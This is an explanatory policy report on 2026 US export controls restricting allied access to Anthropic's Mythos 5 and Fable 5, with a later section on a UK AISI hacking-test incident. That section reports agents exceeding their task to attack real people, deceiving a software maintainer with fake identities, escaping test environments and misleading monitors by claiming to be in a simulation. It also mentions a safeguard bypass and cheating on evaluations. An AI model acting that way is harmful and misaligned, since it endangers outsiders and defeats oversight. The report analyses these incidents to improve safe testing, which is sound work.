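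The known disputes with Anthropic during ENISA's long wait were about secure access and the company's reach into EU systems, and export controls then stopped the talks altogether. The Commission had said it would seek access under the AI Act if necessary once its powers took effect on 2 August, but European regulation probably does not explain the wait, since OpenAI faced the same law and gave ENISA its models quickly. Pressure from Parliament may have produced the offer in May, though the Commission has not said whether it did.

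None of these explanations accounts for why Britain's banks still had no date for access in July. The closest ally's government supported them, Anthropic had said it was willing, and Britain's institute had already tested the model. Japan's banks had gained access three weeks after meeting Bessent. A direct commitment from the US Treasury may have made the difference, but one case is weak evidence. Bailey said he could not explain why the process differed between AI companies. Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military use of its models is a plausible reason, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

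## The US export controls of June 2026 and their effect on allies

In April and May 2026 the White House slowed foreign access to Mythos by objecting to Anthropic's plans. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a legal order barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with no exception for allied governments or their institutes. The department lifted the order within three weeks. But the order relied on the claim that using a model on an American server can count as an export. If that claim is correct, the US government can stop almost any allied test.

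### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

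A company exports an item when it sends it out of the United States, whether by ship or by email. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. For example, if a developer in California gives controlled design documents to a Japanese engineer who has a work visa but not permanent residence, it has exported them to Japan.

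A release has to reveal the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code.

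Most exports to friendly countries need no licence. BIS usually creates a licence requirement by adding a type of item to a public list, but it can also impose one by writing privately to a single company. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

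Anthropic's letter cited the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers exports that might serve the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

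The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress in July that a letter of this kind did not require their review and that none had taken place (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in a decision that cut off all of them.

### Whether hosted use is an export

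In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things a company might be exporting when a foreigner uses its model: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export control law best, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on the weights alone would have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its customers or the allied institutes.

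Some answers might also qualify. If a model writes working attack code, that text is arguably information needed to develop or use a hacking tool that the regulations already control. Most answers contain no such information, so to block all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

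The letter went further and treated access itself as the export. BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June 2026. It had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Kim (2026), in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, describes the resulting gap, in which technology can spread through access alone while export rules assume that somebody ships something. The House of Representatives tried to close the gap in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

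The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, which may eventually transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that if object code does not count as a release of technology just because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, a model's answers should not count as one just because they could be used for distillation.

Commerce probably has the weaker case on ordinary queries, but institutes often get more than customers do. A developer that sends AISI the design of its filters or an account of its training methods has exported technology in the traditional sense. This made little difference while such exports to Britain needed no licence. If Commerce required one, it would have a stronger legal case for blocking these exports than for blocking queries.

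The courts may never decide whether the order was valid, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after an American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the order. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so a developer that ignored such an order because its lawyers thought it invalid would be taking a large risk.

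### The weights rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had tried to control models through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, but an exception covered recipients with headquarters in 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France and Germany. Singapore and Kenya, both members of the international network of institutes, were not on the list.

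The AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of copies of a model's weights, so it would not have restricted testing of a model hosted on its developer's own servers. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, and said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

By June 2026, Commerce therefore had no control on model weights in force and no published list of trusted allies. The letter it sent was much broader than the old rule and treated British and Chinese officials alike.

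### From the executive order to the restoration

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). As RUSI points out, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so an ally cannot tell from public documents whether a particular model is covered.

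On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. AISI, the US government and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

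A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement also covered indirect use, such as an office program that passes a foreign worker's requests to the model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

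On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to the letter and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the model too. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list includes more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These terms excluded British officials at AISI, even though a British engineer employed by an American company on the list could use Mythos 5.

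Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing, but none of its commitments mentioned an allied institute.

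### When foreign users regained access

| User | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations and their foreign staff | From 1 July | From 26 June |
| Foreign companies in Glasswing | From 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June; some had it by mid-July |
| AISI | From 1 July, as an ordinary customer | By July; exact date unpublished |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | From 1 July, as an ordinary customer | First tests confirmed on 10 September |
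| Other allied institutes | From 1 July, as ordinary customers | No public record |

The dates for Fable 5 describe the public version. An institute that wanted a version with the safeguards off still had to ask Anthropic.

AISI had Mythos 5 by that July, according to its account of a test that month. ENISA received the model three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). South Korean members of Glasswing, including the government's internet security agency, had joined about ten days before the ban and had not yet put the model to practical use, according to SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The ban therefore delayed them but probably did not interrupt any work in progress.

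Anthropic said on 30 June that the controls on both models had ended, but it was still coordinating with the US government on when foreign partners could have Mythos 5. The government thus kept a say over exports that no longer needed a licence. Even an ally that had secured a legal exemption in June might still have had to wait for access in July.

### Why the government acted

The main reason officials gave for the controls was that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after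 begging them for hours to work with us" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the flaws were minor. It later gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders can repeat much of the comparison, and the letter contained no evidence against it. A group of cybersecurity specialists, nearly 80 at first, also told the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

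Kessler told Congress that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, as the American institute was then called. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, officials must have based the ban on something other than the general strength of the safeguards.

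Another reported reason for the controls was espionage. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The person did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but Anthropic's statement does not rule out the claim, since a government might well keep such a suspicion from the company.

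White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and had then added about 50 more, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The officials said they had been considering export controls for weeks. Wired later identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, as the organisation that worried them because of alleged ties to China. In early June, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

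The public evidence against SK Telecom is weak. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese semiconductor and energy interests, but the group's chip maker, SK hynix, also has large interests in China and joined Glasswing at the same time. The reports mention a request to remove only SK Telecom. The company denied having ties to China, and on 17 June Anthropic named it as a local partner when opening an office in Seoul.

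These accounts are consistent if officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of foreign partners when Amazon told them about the bypass, which is roughly what Wired's sources described. For allied governments, the SK Telecom episode matters more than the bypass, because Anthropic could repair a filter in two weeks, but a company in Seoul cannot quickly change who owns it or where its parent invests.

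An administration official also said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the model had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason would justify giving American agencies a head start over everyone else, including allies, even if Fable's safeguards had been perfect.

### How allies responded

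The British government asked for an exemption the following weekend. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials indicated any relaxation would more likely apply to the whole world. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply worldwide. Another official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical", in a story reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026).

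Other politicians concluded that their countries depended too much on American technology. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying. Many of these critics already wanted more independence, and the EU had proposed its package on technological sovereignty before the ban. The ban gave them a vivid example of this dependence, but no allied country had a comparable model of its own to switch to.

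G7 leaders met in France a few days after the letter. Officials there discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies but did not discuss the directive itself.

Members of the international network of AI safety institutes discussed the US restrictions in July, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, said the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts and that delegates wanted earlier access to relevant US information before Washington took similar action again (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

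The request was modest, since by Kim's account the delegates asked for information, not a veto or an exemption. CAISI was an existing channel for it, because it belonged to the network and was, according to Kessler, where the US government assessed such risks. But CAISI could pass on a warning only if Commerce told it about the letter in advance and let it share the news, and a government that fears a leak might refuse.

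### The arguments over the controls

On 5 June, three days after the executive order and a week before the Commerce Department's letter, the administration insisted in a national security memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington then made Anthropic do this to allied governments. Calling this a contradiction goes too far, because a country can consistently demand reliable supplies for itself and refuse to guarantee them to others. But the administration's own reasoning in the memorandum also explains why an ally would want a guarantee before building its defences around an American model.

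Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a shared crisis and weakens the evidence that all governments need. In June the loss of evidence was small, because AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and the ban was short. An 18-day ban just before a release could have caused a serious loss, because AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks and the ban could have covered the whole testing period.

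Chatham House also says, correctly, that restrictions will not fully stop powerful technology from spreading. This is a weak objection, because defenders can use a delay of a few months to repair their systems, as Anthropic argued when it kept Mythos off public sale.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies the policy choice behind the dispute as one between two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Anthropic's defence relies on this test. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restriction, even if other available tools have it too. The capability test is easier to apply, because officials do not have to know what every rival model can do. Its supporters add that nobody can take back a capability once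 it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

That last argument is strong for weights but much weaker for hosted models, because Anthropic ended all use of both models within hours of receiving the letter. It could not recall the answers that users had already received, including any descriptions of software flaws. An institute that tests a hosted model creates the same kind of risk.

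The ban was also a poor fit for the stated problem. A bypass works for whoever types it, so an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Only the complete shutdown dealt with the bypass, and Anthropic shut down completely because it could not sort its users by nationality. Barring AISI made even less sense, because finding such weaknesses is part of its job. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of proportionate remedies. In June, for example, the government could have asked Anthropic to suspend public access while vetted testers kept theirs.

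Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, because the order treated allies and adversaries alike and, in practice, cut off Americans too. But losing access overnight is just as disruptive whatever the motive, whether for a hospital, a bank or an institute in the middle of a test.

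### How an exemption for institutes could work

The letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, so Commerce could have exempted AISI by adding one line to the letter's annex. The "completely illogical" objection therefore cannot be a legal one. The official may have meant that the risk was the same in every country. But by late June Lutnick had accepted that more than 100 recipients had adequate safeguards, and he could have made the same judgement about AISI, a single government office in London.

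An annex is only one of several routes.

| Route | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a particular export | Commerce, with other departments reviewing | Conditions can fit one test | May take longer than the testing period |
| Named institutes in an annex to a letter | Commerce | Takes days | Commerce can remove a name at any time |
| Exception in the published regulations | Commerce, by rule | Covers future models and all developers | Slow to write; a new letter might override it |
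| Exemption under an act of Congress | Congress, then the department concerned | Hardest to withdraw | Can take years |

#### The exception for cooperating governments

Section 740.11 of the export regulations already lets companies send many controlled items without a licence to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use. The list includes every country in the network of institutes except Kenya. AISI is part of a government department, so it should count as an agency. ENISA and the EU's AI Office have a weaker claim to the exception, because it refers to national governments and NATO, not to the EU.

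An allied institute probably could not have used the exception to get around the order in June, because section 744.22, on which the letter relied, appears to preserve only the part that covers the US government's own needs.

The exception could matter more if Commerce replaced private letters with a public control. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above some technical threshold in a holding category for newly controlled items. When Commerce used this category in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images, it required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. A rule on frontier models could similarly exempt listed institutes from the start, but its drafters would have to include the exemption expressly, because the ordinary exceptions mostly do not apply to items in the holding category.

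#### What AUKUS shows

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Since September 2024, approved companies and government bodies in the three countries have been able to exchange many military items without individual American licences. The exemption is part of the State Department's arms rules, so it would not have covered a model that the Commerce Department controlled.

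The exemption for Britain and Australia shows that American law can favour particular allies, and what they may have to do in return. Congress first had to authorise the exemption, and the State Department had to find that British and Australian export controls were comparable to American ones. The exemption still covers only approved users and excludes a list of sensitive technologies. The process took three years, even though both countries are among Washington's closest allies. The same process for frontier models would finish too late for any model now in testing, and Japan and South Korea would have to start from the beginning.

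#### What the text would have to say

A workable exemption might read, "No licence is required to give a listed institute and its staff, of any nationality, hosted access to a covered model and related safety information for evaluation." Each part of this wording addresses a problem that arose in June.

Listing institutes instead of countries would let the US government trust AISI without trusting every British company, which should address the concern behind the SK Telecom dispute. The words "of any nationality" matter because an institute may employ people from third countries. Hosted access does not give institutes a copy of the weights, the one thing that nobody could take back. The reference to safety information is necessary because sharing details of filters and training is the part of an institute's access that most clearly counts as an export.

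The definition of a covered model should include future models. The June letters named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months after its predecessor. An exemption tied to a model's name would have been out of date by then.

The exemption would also need a rule about sharing results. If Commerce treated a model's answers as controlled technology, AISI might need permission to show a transcript to the Japanese institute, or even to a Japanese colleague in London. The rule could let institutes share conclusions freely but require consent to share raw transcripts or working attacks.

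Withdrawal of an exemption is the hardest point to negotiate. Lutnick kept the power to change the annex at any time, and an American government is unlikely to give up that power over a model it considers dangerous. It might agree to let an institute finish a test in progress unless that institute had suffered a leak. An institute with two weeks of access would benefit more from this than from a longer exemption that could end at any time.

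Allies have one reason to hesitate before asking for an exemption. An institute that accepts one implicitly accepts that hosted testing requires it, and that claim is the weakest part of Commerce's legal case. In practice, allies have little to gain by holding out, because the developer would face the penalties and will want written permission whether or not the law requires it.

A developer permitted to share its model would not be obliged to do so. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September, two months after the June controls ended, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

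## A testing incident at the UK institute and the security changes that followed

By July 2026 AISI had access to Claude Mythos 5, which American export controls had kept from it in June. Before the end of the month, AI agents in one of AISI's tests had acted against real people and a real software project.

### What AISI disclosed

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two practice networks on which seven models made 122 attempts in total at hacking challenges. AISI had turned off the developers' hacking filters. It had also connected the agents to the open internet, mainly so that they could download tools.

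In ten of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44. The rates, about 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for Sol, suggest a real difference between the two models, although the runs were not fully independent because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

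AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects. It admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this had depended on human vigilance. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The staff caught it through general monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran.

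Errors in the test only partly explain the incident. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs, agents had the instructions they needed and still went outside the task. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

AISI also acknowledged that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Two recent events, both on 21 July, had given it reason to do so. AISI published a finding of cheating in all its hacking evaluations, according to its list of posts, and OpenAI disclosed a security incident of its own.

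### What Anthropic and AISI concluded about the model

Both organisations published investigations of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic called the deception of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

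AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's own understanding of who might get hurt.

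Newer models behaved better in these simulations, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains much of the improvement, good results in simulation are weak evidence of how a model will behave when a test accidentally reaches real people.

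### How this differs from theft

The weights stayed with the developers throughout. Many of the controls RUSI proposed for outside testers, such as hardware keys for logins, are meant to stop a thief from using a tester's access. They would have made no difference in July, because AISI was an authorised tester using its own login.

The July incident also put different people at risk than model theft does. When a thief copies a model, the developer suffers the first loss, so it has a strong reason to prevent the theft. In July the risk fell on software maintainers who had no connection with AISI, Anthropic or OpenAI and had not agreed to take part. They could have lived anywhere, so a British institute's test of an American company's model can harm someone in Brazil.

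Hosted access lets the developer intervene. Anthropic reported in September that its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably caught behaviour of this kind. AISI doesn't want its requests logged, but a monitor could check each request and then discard it.

### Who is answerable

The Record reported that the incidents of that summer raised questions about liability across the industry. AISI found no harm resulting from its own incident, so there is little to sue over in that case. A liability dispute over a more damaging incident could involve the developer, the institute and two governments.

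AISI is a government office, so suing it would in effect mean suing the British government. It also had the most control, because it wrote the task, opened the internet connection and decided how to monitor the runs. AISI accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

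Anthropic bears some responsibility because it trained a model that would do this, and its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. It could reply that it supplied the model without filters at the tester's request, and that the test was meant to find dangerous behaviour. That is a good defence unless Anthropic already knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and did not warn AISI, in which case it should share the blame for what followed. According to Forkast, Anthropic paused all its own hacking evaluations on 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action at AISI.

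The US government has the weakest connection to the harm. It had a say in which foreign partners received Mythos 5, but it did not design or run the test. It would be easier to blame if it began to inspect and approve foreign institutes' testing systems, since a victim could then ask why it had approved a bad one.

Victims abroad would probably pursue the developer first, regardless of who was most at fault. Governments have broad immunity from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed an American's suit against Ethiopia over spyware on his home computer in Maryland, because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. A victim could sue the British government in Britain, but few volunteer programmers would do that over a week of lost work. An American victim could sue an American company much more easily. A developer therefore has good reason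 to ask an allied institute for an indemnity, a promise to cover claims arising from the institute's tests.

### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would stop granting internet access by default and require staff to justify each connection, as it already did in its other evaluations. It would also monitor tests in real time and be able to block actions outside the task. Finally, it would redesign the tests to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task had a permitted solution.

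Several AISI teams worked on the changes with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that all three changes were in place and that it could resume most of its evaluations that week. AISI called this the first phase of the work, so some testing and security improvements were still to come.

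The pause lasted about two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the middle of it. AISI could still study the model safely in simulations, and reported on 28 September that it made unsanctioned attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The US government's request to see new models first also came during the pause, but the timing alone is not evidence that the two were connected.

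AISI also began looking for earlier incidents it might have missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 old test records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It planned an independent review by METR, though the two were still settling its scope when AISI disclosed the incident. An outside review is important because AISI both designed the new controls and judged them good enough to resume testing.

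By December AISI was publishing results from Zero Energy, its hardest practice network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help. AISI disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than it intended. The error suggests that AISI's new checks on test design do not catch every mistake, though it is not evidence of danger to outsiders.

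### Similar incidents at the developers

Developers had the same trouble in the same months, in tests that no foreign government was running.

| Tests | Connection to the outside | Harm found | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internet access switched on deliberately | No evidence of harm; limited effects | Security staff noticed traffic three days after the behaviour began |
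| Anthropic, using tests built by a partner | Internet access left on by mistake | Break-ins at outside organisations; in one, copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic searched old records; it found an incident from January in August |
| OpenAI | Agents escaped the test environment | A break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI missed earlier warning signs |

Anthropic's four incidents involved four models and seven runs. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and their makers and testers believed this was true. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The incident missed in the first search is a reason for caution about AISI's much smaller audit.

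In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation after concluding that the models had been reckless and had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

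OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in shows significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Meta had a similar incident, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed more cases on the same day as AISI.

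Capable models, missing filters and a route to the internet were common causes of the incidents at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the fault was not particular to foreign government testing. The known damage from AISI's incident was smaller than from either of the others. AISI's judgement is more open to criticism because it opened the connection on purpose, but a deliberate policy is easier to correct than an unnoticed misconfiguration. The published cases can't show which kind of tester is safest, because organisations run different numbers of tests and some may not have found or disclosed their own incidents.

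### What a tester should have to show

Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it would prefer shared good practice, which could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to impose rules on developers. In its advice for testers, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency recommends limited permissions, passwords or keys that expire quickly, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

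A developer could draw on these incidents to turn such advice into conditions for access. A tester should have to prove that its network is closed, because Anthropic's partner stated in the prompt that it was when the connection was in fact open. Before loading the model, staff could run a harmless program that tries to reach the internet by every available route. Agents that need tools could get them from an approved local store. This makes a test somewhat less realistic and may understate what a well-equipped attacker could do, but that is acceptable for most tests.

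The tester should also demonstrate a live monitor on a staged breach. The monitor should watch the agent's actions, because its written reasoning can mislead. When Anthropic tried newer monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. The developer should measure response time from the first forbidden action. AISI's response took an hour from the alarm but three days from the start of the behaviour.

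Someone other than the test's designers should confirm that the task has a permitted solution and that the prompt states its limits. The tester also needs a named official who can stop a run at any hour, a plan for warning victims in other countries, and an agreement with the developer on who pays. In return, the developer should promise to tell every tester promptly when it finds that a model has attacked real systems.

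American institutes and private contractors should meet the same conditions, since their tests can cause the same harm. One independent reviewer could inspect an institute and share the result with every developer, so that a small institute would not have to repeat the inspection for each company. An institute that could not yet pass could still give written questions about biology to a model with its safeguards off. The model might write something dangerous, but without tools or a network connection it could not send it to anyone.

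## Washington's request to test models before Britain, September and October 2026

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic released powerful new models in the first days of September 2026. Only OpenAI had let Britain's AISI test its model before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American agencies had tested them, which may explain why Anthropic didn't give AISI early access.

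### Two releases in three days

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and a companion model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. It limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations", according to the announcement quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners.

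About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a further concern in Britain, that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

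The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. If Politico was correct about Claude 3, it had also happened in 2024, but early access had since become normal. Around the start of August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had released the model on 3 September.

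AISI published results from its GPT-6 Astra test on 28 September. It had asked the model to complete a hacking evaluation and watched whether it would attack outsiders in the process. OpenAI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so AISI used Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the entire scenario and nothing reaches a real computer (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)). The model invented fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects. It carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

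Mythos 5.1 was an obvious candidate for the same test, because its predecessor had done these things to real people in AISI's July incident. AISI had paused its riskiest hacking evaluations until October, so it could not have tested Mythos 5.1 on its practice networks in September anyway. But it could have run the simulations, asked the model about biological weapons or tried to break its safeguards.

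### The request and its reversal

Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

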